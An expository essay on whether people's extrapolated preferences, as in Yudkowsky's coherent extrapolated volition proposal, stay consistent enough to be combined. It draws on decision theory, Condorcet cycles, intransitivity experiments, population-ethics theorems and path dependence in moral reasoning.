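# Are Extrapolated Preferences Coherent Enough to Be Aggregated?

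## What does it mean to extrapolate preferences, and to call them coherent?

To extrapolate a person's preferences is to work out what they would prefer if they knew more, reasoned better and had the character they wish they had. According to several theories of value, what is good for people, or what they have reason to do, depends more on these improved preferences than on their current ones. A few proposals would also combine many people's improved preferences into one collective choice. Whether this is possible depends on how consistent those preferences are, both within each person and between people.

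The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduces extrapolation with an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond that he knows is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the person he asks knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request, but it would hardly count as helping him.

Yudkowsky describes Fred's mistake in four ways. First, Fred would have been happier opening box B. Second, if he takes A he will predictably wish he had taken B, whereas if he takes B he will be satisfied. Third, he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and "A" was only his guess about which box that was. Fourth, he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. All four descriptions favor box B, so a helper can rely on any of them. In other cases they can favor different choices, since a person might choose differently with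 better information and be no happier. Extrapolation builds on the fourth description. It starts with what the person would choose if they knew more, then extends the condition to changes in their reasoning and character. Yudkowsky calls the result the person's volition, as opposed to their decision.

Philosophers had taken this step before him. In the 1980s, Peter Railton identified a person's good with what an ideal advisor would want for them, where the advisor is the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning. In the 1990s, Michael Smith argued that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. Both versions distinguish the improved self from the actual self it chooses for. For example, a Fred who knows where the diamond is doesn't need a lesson in choosing boxes, but he might well want the actual Fred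 to have one.

The boxes are an easy case because Fred lacks only one fact. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI, and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. To answer it, he would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds who went through all this would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

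Extrapolating preferences requires a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic." It takes in knowledge of Fred's mind and of the world and produces an account of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky concedes that the label guarantees nothing, since someone could also apply it to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads an answer from the waving leaves. Any statement about someone's extrapolated preferences therefore depends on the choice of procedure, and two reasonable procedures might give different answers.

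In a later essay, *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains how people can be wrong about their own values. His example is Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. On this account, Bob's morality resembles a short program that produces a long output, which Bob cannot simply read off. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He may have formed his idea of personhood while confused about consciousness. Or a religious upbringing that he no longer regards as a valid influence may still bias his judgement without his noticing. Only the first error is much like Fred's mistake about the box. Correcting the other two changes how Bob thinks about what matters, and it is much less obvious where that sort of correction should stop.

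### Consistency within one person

In economics and decision theory, a preference compares two options. The notation x ≽ y means that a person regards x as at least as good as y. If x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, the person strictly prefers x to y. For example, someone who would always take tea over coffee strictly prefers tea. If both hold, the person is indifferent between x and y.

Preferences are complete when, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who can rank every dish on a menu, ties included, has complete preferences over the menu. Someone torn between a career in medicine and a career in music may not have complete preferences over the two careers. She prefers neither, and she is still torn if the medical job's pay rises slightly. This suggests that she is not indifferent either, because if she were, the rise should have made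 her prefer medicine. Such a gap in a ranking is called incompleteness, and it is harder to deal with than a tie.

Transitivity requires that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. The plainest violation is a cycle. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's ideas on an explanatory wiki, gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The page cites experiments in behavioural economics as evidence that people do this. An experimenter can choose three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality, and each choice then makes sense on its own even though the three form a cycle. This is a practical problem as well as a logical one, because if the person would pay a penny for each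 swap to a topping they like better, a trader can take them from onions to mushrooms to pineapple and back to onions, leaving them three pence poorer.

A utility function assigns every option a number so that the person regards x as at least as good as y exactly when x's number is at least as high. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, one such function assigns 3 to tea, 2 to coffee and 1 to water. With a finite list of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. When they are, each option's number can simply be the count of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. The pizza eater's preferences have no utility function. Onions would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushrooms, and mushrooms a higher one than onions, so the number for onions would have to be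 higher than itself.

These numbers show only the order of the tea drinker's preferences, so 300, 2 and 1 would represent them just as well. Measuring how strongly she prefers tea takes more information. The usual method is to ask how large a chance of tea, with water otherwise, she would need to give up a guaranteed coffee. If her preferences over gambles meet some further conditions, her answer determines the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers.

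Internal coherence, meaning consistency within one person's preferences, is therefore a matter of degree. A person with a utility function is at the strong end. The woman torn between careers has no utility function over them, but she may have no cycles in her preferences, which satisfies a weaker standard. The pizza eater fails even that standard, but only about toppings, and may be entirely consistent about everything else.

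### The 2004 proposal

Yudkowsky wrote about Fred because he was looking for a goal to give a very powerful AI, assuming somebody had solved the technical problem of giving it one. He did not trust programmers to write a list of moral principles, since they might get it wrong and be unable to correct it. He proposed that the AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind, which is roughly what humanity's extrapolated preferences agree on. He meant CEV as a starting procedure that could replace itself if people's extrapolated preferences were for something else.

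His statement of CEV, which he calls poetic, describes what people would wish for under several conditions. One is that they knew more, as in the diamond case. Another is that they thought faster, which also covers thinking better. For example, someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

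Yudkowsky's extrapolation also assumes that people are more the people they wish they were. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his decision, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The extrapolation also assumes that people have "grown up farther together", because people influence each other all the time, and someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would not be a good guide to what they would come to want.

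The remaining conditions concern how to use the results. CEV relies on them where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where wishes "cohere rather than interfere". It also applies people's wishes to the extrapolation itself. The procedure first determines whether Fred would want a given desire to count, then works out what the desires that count imply.

Yudkowsky named three quantities that measure how far a real extrapolation departs from the simple case of Fred's boxes. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they are still useful.

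An extrapolation has spread when it could have several results. For example, there is spread if you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. There is no spread if we can predict whether you will want one.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Your preferences would be muddled if you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't. Fred would also be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in B or to discuss what should happen if he were wrong, and was then outraged to find A empty.

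Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At a medium distance, you would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. At a long distance, you would find the result incomprehensible.

These quantities can vary separately. A person might have two possible futures and hold perfectly consistent preferences in each, which is spread without muddle. The banana complainer's preferences are muddled but may be wholly predictable. And a preference could be both certain and consistent but too distant for its owner to understand. Muddle also covers more than cycles. The banana case has only two options, and the preference between them flips depending on which one the person has. No fixed pair of numbers for "banana" and "no banana" fits that pattern,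 even though it involves no cycle among three options.

### Two questions in one word

Yudkowsky defines coherence in CEV as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions have little muddle or spread on the point at issue and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence also rises when people back a wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is muddled. In his example, a minor and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and unmuddled one held by 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but if one multiplied the number of people by the weight of each person's preference, each preference in the smaller group would need more than six times the weight of each in the larger. Arbital applies this idea to vegans, arguing that most people, extrapolated, would probably gain little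 from hurting animals, so a small group who strongly opposed it ought to be able to prevent it. The 2004 essay also sets a higher standard for acting on a wish than for holding back, though before finishing it Yudkowsky began to doubt whether such rules belonged in the starting procedure at all.

In decision theory, by contrast, coherence ordinarily means consistency within one person, which can occur with or without agreement between people. Two people with perfectly consistent preferences may want opposite things for the same piece of land, one a forest and the other a farm. Two people could also both have the onion, pineapple and mushroom cycle. They would agree on every comparison between those toppings, but neither would rank any topping above both of the others. Below, "internal coherence" means consistency within a person, and "agreement" means overlap between people.

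CEV still links coherence within a person to agreement between people, because it gives a person's wish less weight when that wish is muddled. Muddled people could not produce strong agreement in Yudkowsky's sense even if they all voiced the same opinion.

Extrapolation might also change how much people agree. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Sally thinks abortion is right and Bob disagrees. Each expects that most people would come to share his or her view after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. If both are answering the same question, at least one of them is mistaken, and correcting the mistake should bring them closer. But they may be guided by fundamentally different standards, in which case no amount of information would settle the matter. Yudkowsky thinks this is an extreme thing to say about a fellow human being. However, LessWrong's reference page *Coherent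 Extrapolated Volition* lists, among the proposal's main problems, the possibility that human values may not converge.

The same page quotes a clarification that Yudkowsky made after 2004. He wrote that "coherent" means an AI built on this plan should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, which may not be coherent as a whole. Where the extrapolation could settle at several end points, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and "not try to decide itself". He was discussing an AI run on "an extrapolated human", so he was applying the word to one mind, although in 2004 he had defined it as agreement between many. This may be part of why readers have found the term confusing.

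Given this clarification, finding a person whose extrapolated preferences contain a contradiction would not refute CEV, because the proposal allows for such people. But the AI acts only on the coherent parts of extrapolated preferences, so the proposal still requires some coherence on questions that matter. We cannot learn from the definition how much coherence would survive extrapolation and would have to investigate that separately.

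### Consistent people, inconsistent group

Aggregation means forming one collective ranking or choice from many people's preferences. In a simple example from Arbital, two people ask you for juice and you can carry only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, you should bring that. Otherwise, you find a kind that one of them likes and the other does not much mind, and toss a coin or something similar to decide who gets their way.

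This kind of common sense can fail with three people and three options. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described the problem in 1785. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is complete and transitive, and each person has a utility function. If they vote on the options two at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, with the votes of persons 1 and 3. B beats C with the votes of persons 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of persons 2 and 3. The majority's preferences form a cycle, like the pizza eater's, though no individual's preferences do.

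Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative. Whoever sets the order of voting can also get any of the three outcomes without changing anyone's vote. If the group votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the final winner, and starting with C against A makes B the final winner. Arrow's theorem extends the difficulty beyond majority voting to a very wide class of rules for combining rankings.

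CEV is not a majority vote, and weighing the strength of people's wishes can avoid the cycles that majority voting can produce. If everyone's preferences came as numbers on a common scale, one could add up the numbers for each option, and the totals could not form a cycle. But a person has such numbers only if their own preferences are consistent enough to yield a utility function that records strength as well as order. Someone also has to specify how one person's scale compares with another's. Adding up strengths therefore prevents cycles in the group's preferences, but it requires each member's own preferences to be quite coherent.

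Condorcet's cycle can also arise within one person. The three rankings could come from three considerations that the person cares about equally, or from three different selves that the person might grow into. A majority of the rankings would then place A above B, a majority would place B above C, and a majority would place C above A.

Extrapolation may remove such inconsistencies before anyone tries to combine preferences. Many look like the effects of ignorance or haste, and a pizza eater who saw the cycle laid out might well drop one of the three preferences. But learning also gives people new things to care about, and Yudkowsky allows that extrapolating Fred's wish to be a better person can "amplify, or reduce" his spread. Someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia. Someone unsure what kind of person to become may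 find that this doubt unsettles millions of other decisions. Yudkowsky says this about spread, but the same may be true of inconsistency. A person could enter the extrapolation with a rough but usable ranking and leave it with preferences that no longer form a ranking, which would be harder to combine with other people's.

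## How could extrapolation make one person's preferences less consistent?

Extrapolation can give a person more options to compare, more considerations to compare them by, principles that apply to extreme cases, and a say over which of their own wishes should count. Each of these changes can produce cycles or contradictions in their preferences. Sometimes extrapolation creates the inconsistency, and sometimes the inconsistency was latent, meaning the person would already have shown it if asked the right questions. A latent inconsistency is a weaker objection to extrapolating because the person has it either way.

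### More options

Suppose someone is choosing between five apartments and has a strict preference between every two of them. We can check her preferences for cycles by looking only at groups of three. If she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, then either preference between A and C creates a shorter cycle. The cycle is A, B, C if she prefers C to A, and A, C, D if she prefers A to C.

With n options there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 such triples, or 10 for five apartments and 1,140 for twenty. Suppose each triple had a 1 per cent chance of being a cycle, independently of the others. With five apartments, the chance that she has no cycles would be about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰). With twenty, it would be about 0.001 per cent (0.99¹¹⁴⁰), and she would have eleven cycles on average.

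The triples overlap, so they cannot be independent. For example, four options contain four triples, and at most two of those can be cycles. A bigger problem is that whether cycles occur depends on how she compares apartments. If she gives every apartment a score and always prefers the higher score, she will have no cycles, however many apartments there are. If she compares them in a way that can produce cycles, she will probably have many among the apartments that her method handles badly and none among the rest. The calculation illustrates how a low error rate could add up, but it is not a forecast of how many cycles she would have.

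Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a method of this sort, taken from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988). An employer thinks intelligence matters far more than experience, but he knows that IQ tests are imprecise. He therefore treats candidates whose scores differ by less than three points as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. In a slightly altered version of their example, three candidates have IQs of 115, 117 and 119 and seven, three and zero years of experience, respectively. He prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience. But the third scores four points higher than the first, so he prefers the third to the first.

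If the scores had been 100, 115 and 130, he would never have looked at experience, and his preferences would not have formed a cycle. New options can cause a cycle when their scores fill the gaps between old ones, and an extrapolation that considered every possible candidate would fill all the gaps. But the extrapolation would not create the inconsistency, because he was already using the same rule before he met the third candidate.

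A new option can also change a person's preference between two old ones. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss a diner, invented by the statistician Colin Blyth, who always chooses apple pie over cherry. One day the cafeteria also has blueberry pie, and he switches to cherry. His rule is to take whichever pie is most likely to be the tastiest on offer. The quality of each pie varies from day to day. Apple is usually better than cherry, but cherry is the most likely to be the best of the three. Bar-Hillel and Margalit doubt that many diners are like this, since most people care more about how good their pie is than about whether it is better than the others on offer. But for anyone who did follow this rule, the preference between apple and cherry would depend on what else was on the menu.

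Extrapolation can create inconsistency when a person forms preferences among new options that they had no disposition to compare before. Fred the hunter-gatherer has no preferences among most AI designs, even implicitly. If he learned enough to form some and they turned out to be cyclic, it would be odd to say that he had held cyclic preferences all along.

### More considerations

People who learn more also find more things to care about. Suppose someone compares options on several criteria and prefers whichever wins on most of them. With one criterion, her preferences are consistent. With two, she prefers an option only when it wins on both, so she often has no preference, but her preferences cannot form a cycle. With three, she can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of voters.

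The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that preferences based on many criteria tend to be circular, and that utility theory therefore fails to capture people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 62 college students in his experiment chose between three hypothetical marriage partners.

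| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as they would if they chose whichever candidate was better on more criteria. If they had been careless, about half of the cycles should have gone the other way, and the chance of all 17 going this way would have been 1 in 131,072. The other 45 students were consistent, and 21 of them ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent.

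The experiment doesn't show that a quarter of people have cyclic preferences about marriage, because it was informal, the choices were hypothetical, and the candidates' qualities formed exactly the pattern that makes counting produce a cycle. *Transitive Mate Preferences* describes a later experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. All four models of consistent preferences explained their choices better than the four models that allow cycles.

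Someone could try to avoid cycles by requiring more than a bare majority of criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a person who has twelve equally important criteria and prefers one option to another if it wins on at least eleven. Her preferences can still form a cycle, but only among twelve or more options. No criterion can favor each option over the next all the way around a cycle, because it would then rank an option above itself. So each of the twelve criteria must fail to support at least one preference in the cycle, and each preference can lack the support of only one criterion. A person could therefore use this rule all her life without forming a cycle, and form one only when extrapolation gave her more options.

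McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce any pattern of group preferences, even if every voter has a consistent ranking. The same is true when one person compares options by counting the criteria that favor each. We can make A beat B without changing anything else by adding two criteria. One ranks A first, B second, and the other options after them in some order. The other ranks those other options first, in reverse order, and then A and then B. The two criteria cancel out on every pair except A and B. We can do this for each pair in turn, so twenty criteria are enough to produce any pattern of strict preferences over five options. Nobody's actual criteria are likely to line up like this, but the consistency of the criteria guarantees nothing about the result of counting them.

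A good reasoner could avoid cycles, however many criteria she added, by weighing the criteria on a single scale and giving each candidate a total, rather than counting the criteria on which each one wins. May's students could have done this, and perhaps many of the consistent ones did. But weighing requires her to know how much wealth would make up for a given loss of looks, and each new criterion requires another exchange rate. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that counting is most tempting when people find such trade-offs hard and know only which option ranks higher on each criterion. She would certainly learn more about the candidates through extrapolation, but she might not learn the exchange rates, because there may be no fact about her that settles them.

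Some considerations do not fit on such a scale, because they concern the option the person turned down. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give an example with three gambles and three equally likely states of the world.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble offers the same prizes with the same chances, so anyone who valued each gamble on its own would be indifferent. But suppose the gambler compares what she won with what the other gamble would have paid, and being $100 ahead in two states pleases her more than being $200 behind in one upsets her. She will choose A over B, since A is $100 better in two states and $200 worse in the third. For the same reason, she will choose B over C and C over A.

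A trader could make free money from the pizza eater, but would find it hard to do the same with this gambler. She values having A when the alternative was B, so if someone replaces B with C, she faces a different comparison. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that some people could look carefully at a cycle like this and feel no embarrassment. They also say that a person might train herself to care less about regret, which could leave her with better payoffs. Extrapolation should remove the cycle if the gambler wishes she were less prone to regret, but the cycle might well stay if she is content with that part of her character.

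New considerations can create inconsistency that was not already latent in a person's preferences. A student who cared only about intelligence would have ranked May's candidates consistently, however she was asked. If she comes to care about looks and wealth too, and prefers whichever of two candidates is better on more of the three criteria, her preferences form a cycle.

### Principles pushed to their limits

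Other inconsistencies appear only when people apply their principles to extreme cases. In the 1990s the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed what they regarded as counterexamples, or at least serious challenges, to the transitivity of "better than". Their spectrum arguments use a long series of small, individually plausible steps to reach an implausible conclusion.

For example, imagine fifty levels of pain, with a mild itch at level 1 and severe torture at level 50. Option 1 is a year at level 50. Option 2 is three years at level 49, option 3 is nine years at level 48, and so on, so that each option is one level milder than the last and goes on for three times as long. Option 50 is a mild itch that lasts about 2.4 × 10²³ years. (We have to assume that the person lives that long and doesn't get bored.)

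Most people would choose one year of torture (option 1) over three years of something almost as bad (option 2). The same reasoning seems to apply at every step, so they would also choose option 2 over option 3, and so on up to option 49 over option 50, the itch. But most people would choose the itch over the year of torture, which makes a cycle of fifty options. If they have a preference between every two options, there is also a cycle of three. They prefer option 1 to option 2 but option 50 to option 1, so somewhere along the series they must switch from preferring option 1 to preferring the later option. If they switch between options 30 and 31, they prefer 1 to 30, 30 to 31, and 31 to 1.

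One way to make the ranking consistent is to accept that the itch is worse. Multiplying the level of pain by the number of years gives 50 for the torture and 2.4 × 10²³ for the itch. Another is to reject one of the small steps. If there is a limit to how bad pain at a given level can be, however long it lasts, and the limit is lower for milder pains, then tripling the length eventually makes almost no difference and the milder option is better. Both views give a consistent ranking, but each requires giving up something that seemed obvious.

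Rachels instead concluded that "better than" is not transitive, and Temkin argues that we should take this possibility seriously. He suggests that which factors matter may depend on what we are comparing. Length matters most when two pains are almost equally intense, but the difference in kind matters most when one is torture and the other an itch. This resembles the employer's rule of ignoring small differences in IQ and deferring to large ones. On Temkin's account the cycle might not be a mistake, so better reasoning might not give a person any reason to remove it.

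Population ethics, which compares possible populations of different sizes, has a similar problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. Suppose there are a billion people with excellent lives, at 100 on a scale where anything above zero is worth living. Adding another billion people at 40, without affecting the first billion, does not seem to make things worse. Making everyone equal at 72 then seems an improvement, since the average was only 70. If we repeat these two steps often enough, we end up with an enormous population with lives barely worth living. Most people think this is worse than the original billion, although no step seemed to make things worse.

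The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems that use weaker principles than these, which makes it harder to respond that the principles are just too strong. One of the theorems has five conditions, which are roughly as follows.

- If everyone in one population is equally well off, and everyone in another of the same size is worse off than that, the first population is better.
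- A slight advantage for one person is not worth keeping if giving it up would raise enough worse-off people almost to that person's level.
- A slight gain for one person does not outweigh a very large loss for each of some number of others.
- There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is no better than adding any number of people whose lives are worth living.
- Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of people with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

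Arrhenius proved that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. His theorem also covers rankings that leave some populations uncompared, so refusing to compare them doesn't avoid the result unless it also means giving up one of the conditions.

Preferences that followed all five conditions would therefore be inconsistent. Arrhenius did not show that anyone's preferences do follow them, and most people have never compared populations like these. If someone firmly holds these conditions as rules without exceptions, her preferences already conflict, and extrapolation reveals it. But if she only vaguely feels that equality is good and that suffering matters, an extrapolation that turned this feeling into exceptionless rules would create the conflict.

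A thoughtful person who learned of the conflict would plausibly drop a principle. Most philosophers working on these questions try to do this, but they drop different ones. Some accept the enormous population, some deny that adding happy people is harmless, and a few would rather give up transitivity. The theorem shows that the principles can't all be kept, but not which one to drop. Someone who found every principle more convincing than the case for abandoning it might keep them all and remain inconsistent. Or she might stop comparing the troublesome populations, which would mean dropping a principle in those cases and leaving her preferences somewhat incomplete.

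### Wishes about one's own wishes

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that desire. Yudkowsky thinks everyone has some conflict like this, and writes that "any given human is inconsistent under reflection." His extrapolation leaves out desires that a person would not want counted, so it would ignore the smoker's craving unless another wish competed with the wish to be rid of it.

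The method is less helpful when wishes about wishes conflict. Suppose someone wants to be more ambitious and to disregard her longing for contentment, but also wants to be more contented and to disregard her ambition. Under a simple rule that a wish counts unless another wish that counts excludes it, either her ambition counts and her longing for contentment does not, or the reverse. Neither answer contradicts itself, so in Yudkowsky's terms this is spread rather than muddle.

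With three wishes, the rule can have no consistent answer. Suppose her caution excludes her ambition, her ambition excludes her loyalty, and her loyalty excludes her caution. If caution counts, then ambition does not, so loyalty counts and excludes caution. If caution does not count, then ambition does, so loyalty does not, and caution counts after all because nothing excludes it. In general, a ring of wishes that each exclude the next has two consistent answers if the number of wishes is even and none if it is odd.

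A single wish can have the same effect by referring to itself. Someone who distrusts self-improvement might wish that none of her wishes about her own wishes count. This is a wish about her wishes, so if it counts, it excludes itself. If it doesn't count, nothing excludes it, so by the rule it should count. She could fix this by exempting that one wish, and she would probably be happy to.

A more general solution is to let wishes count partly. Suppose each wish has a weight from 0 to 1, equal to 1 minus the weight of the wish that excludes it. The wish that excludes itself then gets a weight of one half, and so do caution, ambition and loyalty. This removes the contradictions, but it makes the case of ambition and contentment less determinate than before, because any two weights that add up to 1 satisfy the rule.

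These conflicts are mostly latent and cause few problems in ordinary life. A person can act on a wish to be ambitious at work and a wish to be contented at weekends without ever deciding which should take priority. Extrapolation makes the conflict matter because it uses such wishes to decide which of her other desires to include. Whether this produces a contradiction depends partly on the rule extrapolation follows.

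### Does extrapolation make a person more coherent overall?

In 2024 several readers of the forum LessWrong argued about this in the comments on Oleg Trott's *Alignment* (2024), which proposed giving a very capable language model the goal of doing what some chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. One commenter replied that Trott had reinvented a single-person version of CEV. Since the proposal involved only one person, the argument that followed was largely about whether that person's extrapolated preferences would be consistent with each other.

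A sceptical commenter collected many earlier objections to CEV and doubted that extrapolation would leave any substantial part of a person's values coherent. A defender of CEV asked the sceptic to hand over all the money in their bank account, since someone with no coherent preferences shouldn't mind. The sceptic replied that they did have preferences now, including one for keeping the money, but that this did not make those preferences coherent.

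The defender's more serious argument was that people already regard some ways of changing as better than others, and extrapolation means trying to follow the better ones. The result should therefore be "at least as coherent as you are right now", and probably more so. The sceptic agreed that extrapolation would always produce some preferences, but thought the coherent part of them might be very small or empty.

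The defender and the sceptic turned out to mean different things by "coherence". The defender treated it as a matter of degree. On this view, someone who notices that a series of bets is bound to lose her money, and changes her preferences to avoid such bets in future, has become more coherent even if she is still far from having a utility function. The defender had no formal measure of coherence and did not expect CEV to produce a utility function. The sceptic found degrees of coherence more confusing than an all-or-nothing standard, and saw no way currently to determine how coherent an extrapolated person would be.

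Different measures of coherence give different answers. Suppose that one in a hundred of the apartment hunter's triples is a cycle. She will probably have no cycles among five apartments and about eleven among twenty. She has become less coherent if we count cycles, but her underlying tendency is unchanged if we measure the proportion of triples that are cycles. Another participant in the discussion of *Alignment* suggested calling a system at least as coherent as you are if you cannot find a series of trades that exploits it. The gambler who feels regret may be perfectly coherent by that test. The person with the fifty pains may be too, because exploiting her would require being able to offer her 2.4 × 10²³ years of itching.

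The defender's claim holds up well when the inconsistency was already latent. If the employer would always have ranked those three candidates in a cycle, finding this out makes him no less coherent than he was, and it gives him a chance to change his rule. The claim is harder to defend when extrapolation introduces new considerations. The student who starts to care about looks and wealth does become less coherent, unless she also learns to weigh them against intelligence. So the claim depends on extrapolation improving people's ways of comparing options at least as fast as it gives them new considerations to weigh.

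The defence is weaker where it relies on people's wishes about their own wishes to pick out the better ways of changing, because those wishes cannot do this when they conflict with each other. The defender also suggested that people could commit at the start never to change in ways that would leave them wanting nothing. This would prevent an empty result, but not a contradictory one.

To test the sceptic's claim, we need to know how much of a ranking a cycle disrupts. If a person has a strict preference between every two options, we can sort the options into blocks so that she prefers everything in a higher block to everything in a lower one. Any cycles are then inside blocks, and the order of the blocks is one reasonable measure of what is coherent in her preferences. The employer's three candidates form a single block, but he still prefers all of them to a candidate with an IQ of 100, and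 prefers one with an IQ of 130 to all of them. The students with cyclic preferences among May's three candidates would presumably have preferred any of them to someone cruel. Cycles among nearly tied options can therefore leave a lot of a ranking intact, probably more than the sceptic expected.

The fifty pains are more favorable to the sceptic. Suppose a person prefers every earlier option in the series to every later one, except that she prefers the itch to the year of torture. Only 48 of the 19,600 triples are cycles, or about 0.24 per cent, so by that measure her preferences are almost perfectly consistent. Still, all fifty options belong to one block, because we can get from any option to any other by following her preferences. Changing one preference would give her a complete ranking, but she would then prefer the year of torture to the itch.

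The sceptic also predicted that a person could end up with almost any values, depending on how the extrapolation proceeded. If so, that would be spread, and each possible result might still be perfectly consistent. Another commenter guessed that extrapolation would be fairly stable at first, for someone twice as clever who thought for ten times as long, but might not approach any single end point as thinking time and intelligence increased without limit. The commenter therefore proposed stopping at a moderate distance. This might also help with consistency, since a person who stopped there would have fewer new options to rank and would less often have to apply her principles to extreme cases such as 2.4 × 10²³ years of itching.

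## Does the result depend on the path the extrapolation takes?

An extrapolation has to present a person with many facts and arguments in some order. If the order affects what she ends up preferring, the question of what she would prefer if she knew more has several answers. This path dependence is one source of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

### Two arguments

Suppose someone has no view on whether to put her family ahead of strangers. Argument P is that a parent who treated her child as one person among billions would fail the child. Argument Q is that a stranger's pain is just as bad as a relative's. She accepts any argument she hears unless she already leans against its conclusion.

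If she hears P first, she accepts it and starts to lean toward her family. She then rejects Q as cold theorizing. If she hears Q first, she leans toward impartiality and rejects P as an excuse for bias. In both cases she starts from the same place and hears the same two arguments, but she ends up with opposite views, each of which may be internally consistent.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* suggests one way the order of arguments could affect the result. On its account, some moral reasoning works by association, so that good or bad feelings about one idea spread to connected ideas. If someone reasons like this, the first argument she hears would change how she feels about many of the ideas in the second before she hears it.

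The woman in the example is very quick to close her mind. We can model a more patient version of her with a score that starts at 0, goes up by 1 when she accepts an argument for favoring family, and goes down by 1 when she accepts one against. She rejects an argument only if her score is already t points or more in the other direction. In the original example, t is 1. Whatever t is, once her score reaches t in either direction, she rejects every argument for the other side, so she never changes sides.

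Now suppose she hears a long series of arguments, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of favoring family. The chance that she settles on family is 1/(1 + (2/3)ᵗ).

| Points needed to close her mind (t) | Chance of settling on the side with more arguments |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

With enough patience, then, the order hardly matters unless the arguments are evenly balanced. In that case she has a 50 per cent chance of ending up on either side, and more patience only delays the result. On average she hears t² arguments before she closes her mind, which is 4 if t is 2 and 100 if t is 10. Real arguments vary in strength and often depend on each other, but we should still expect the most path dependence where the arguments are closely balanced or people make up their minds early.

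### Marcello's objection

A commenter named Marcello raised this problem in 2008, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's series of essays on metaethics. One of them, *The Meaning of Right* (2008), defines rightness so that it includes the arguments that would move Yudkowsky. On this view, two people arguing about what is right are comparing guesses about what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think.

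Marcello saw no reason to expect a coherent result from extrapolation. Small accidents, such as the order of the arguments or "the mood you were in upon hearing them", could affect which arguments you came to trust, and those effects could grow.

The effects of mood are easier to set aside than the effects of order. Yudkowsky writes in the same essay that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing people would still not be right. He could likewise treat a bad mood as an influence he doesn't want to count. An extrapolation could present the same argument to him in many moods and ignore any differences in his responses. Experiments have found that the order of presentation affects even professional philosophers' judgements. Most people would agree that a calm mood is better for thinking than a furious one, but there may be no order that is better in the same way.

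Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed AI should "act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't", which here means acting on whatever the different paths have in common. The number of possible end points is a poor measure of how much they have in common. Suppose a person has views on a hundred separate yes-or-no questions, and the order in which she hears the arguments settles thirty of them, each independently of the others. She then has more than a billion possible end points (2³⁰), but they all agree about the other seventy questions.

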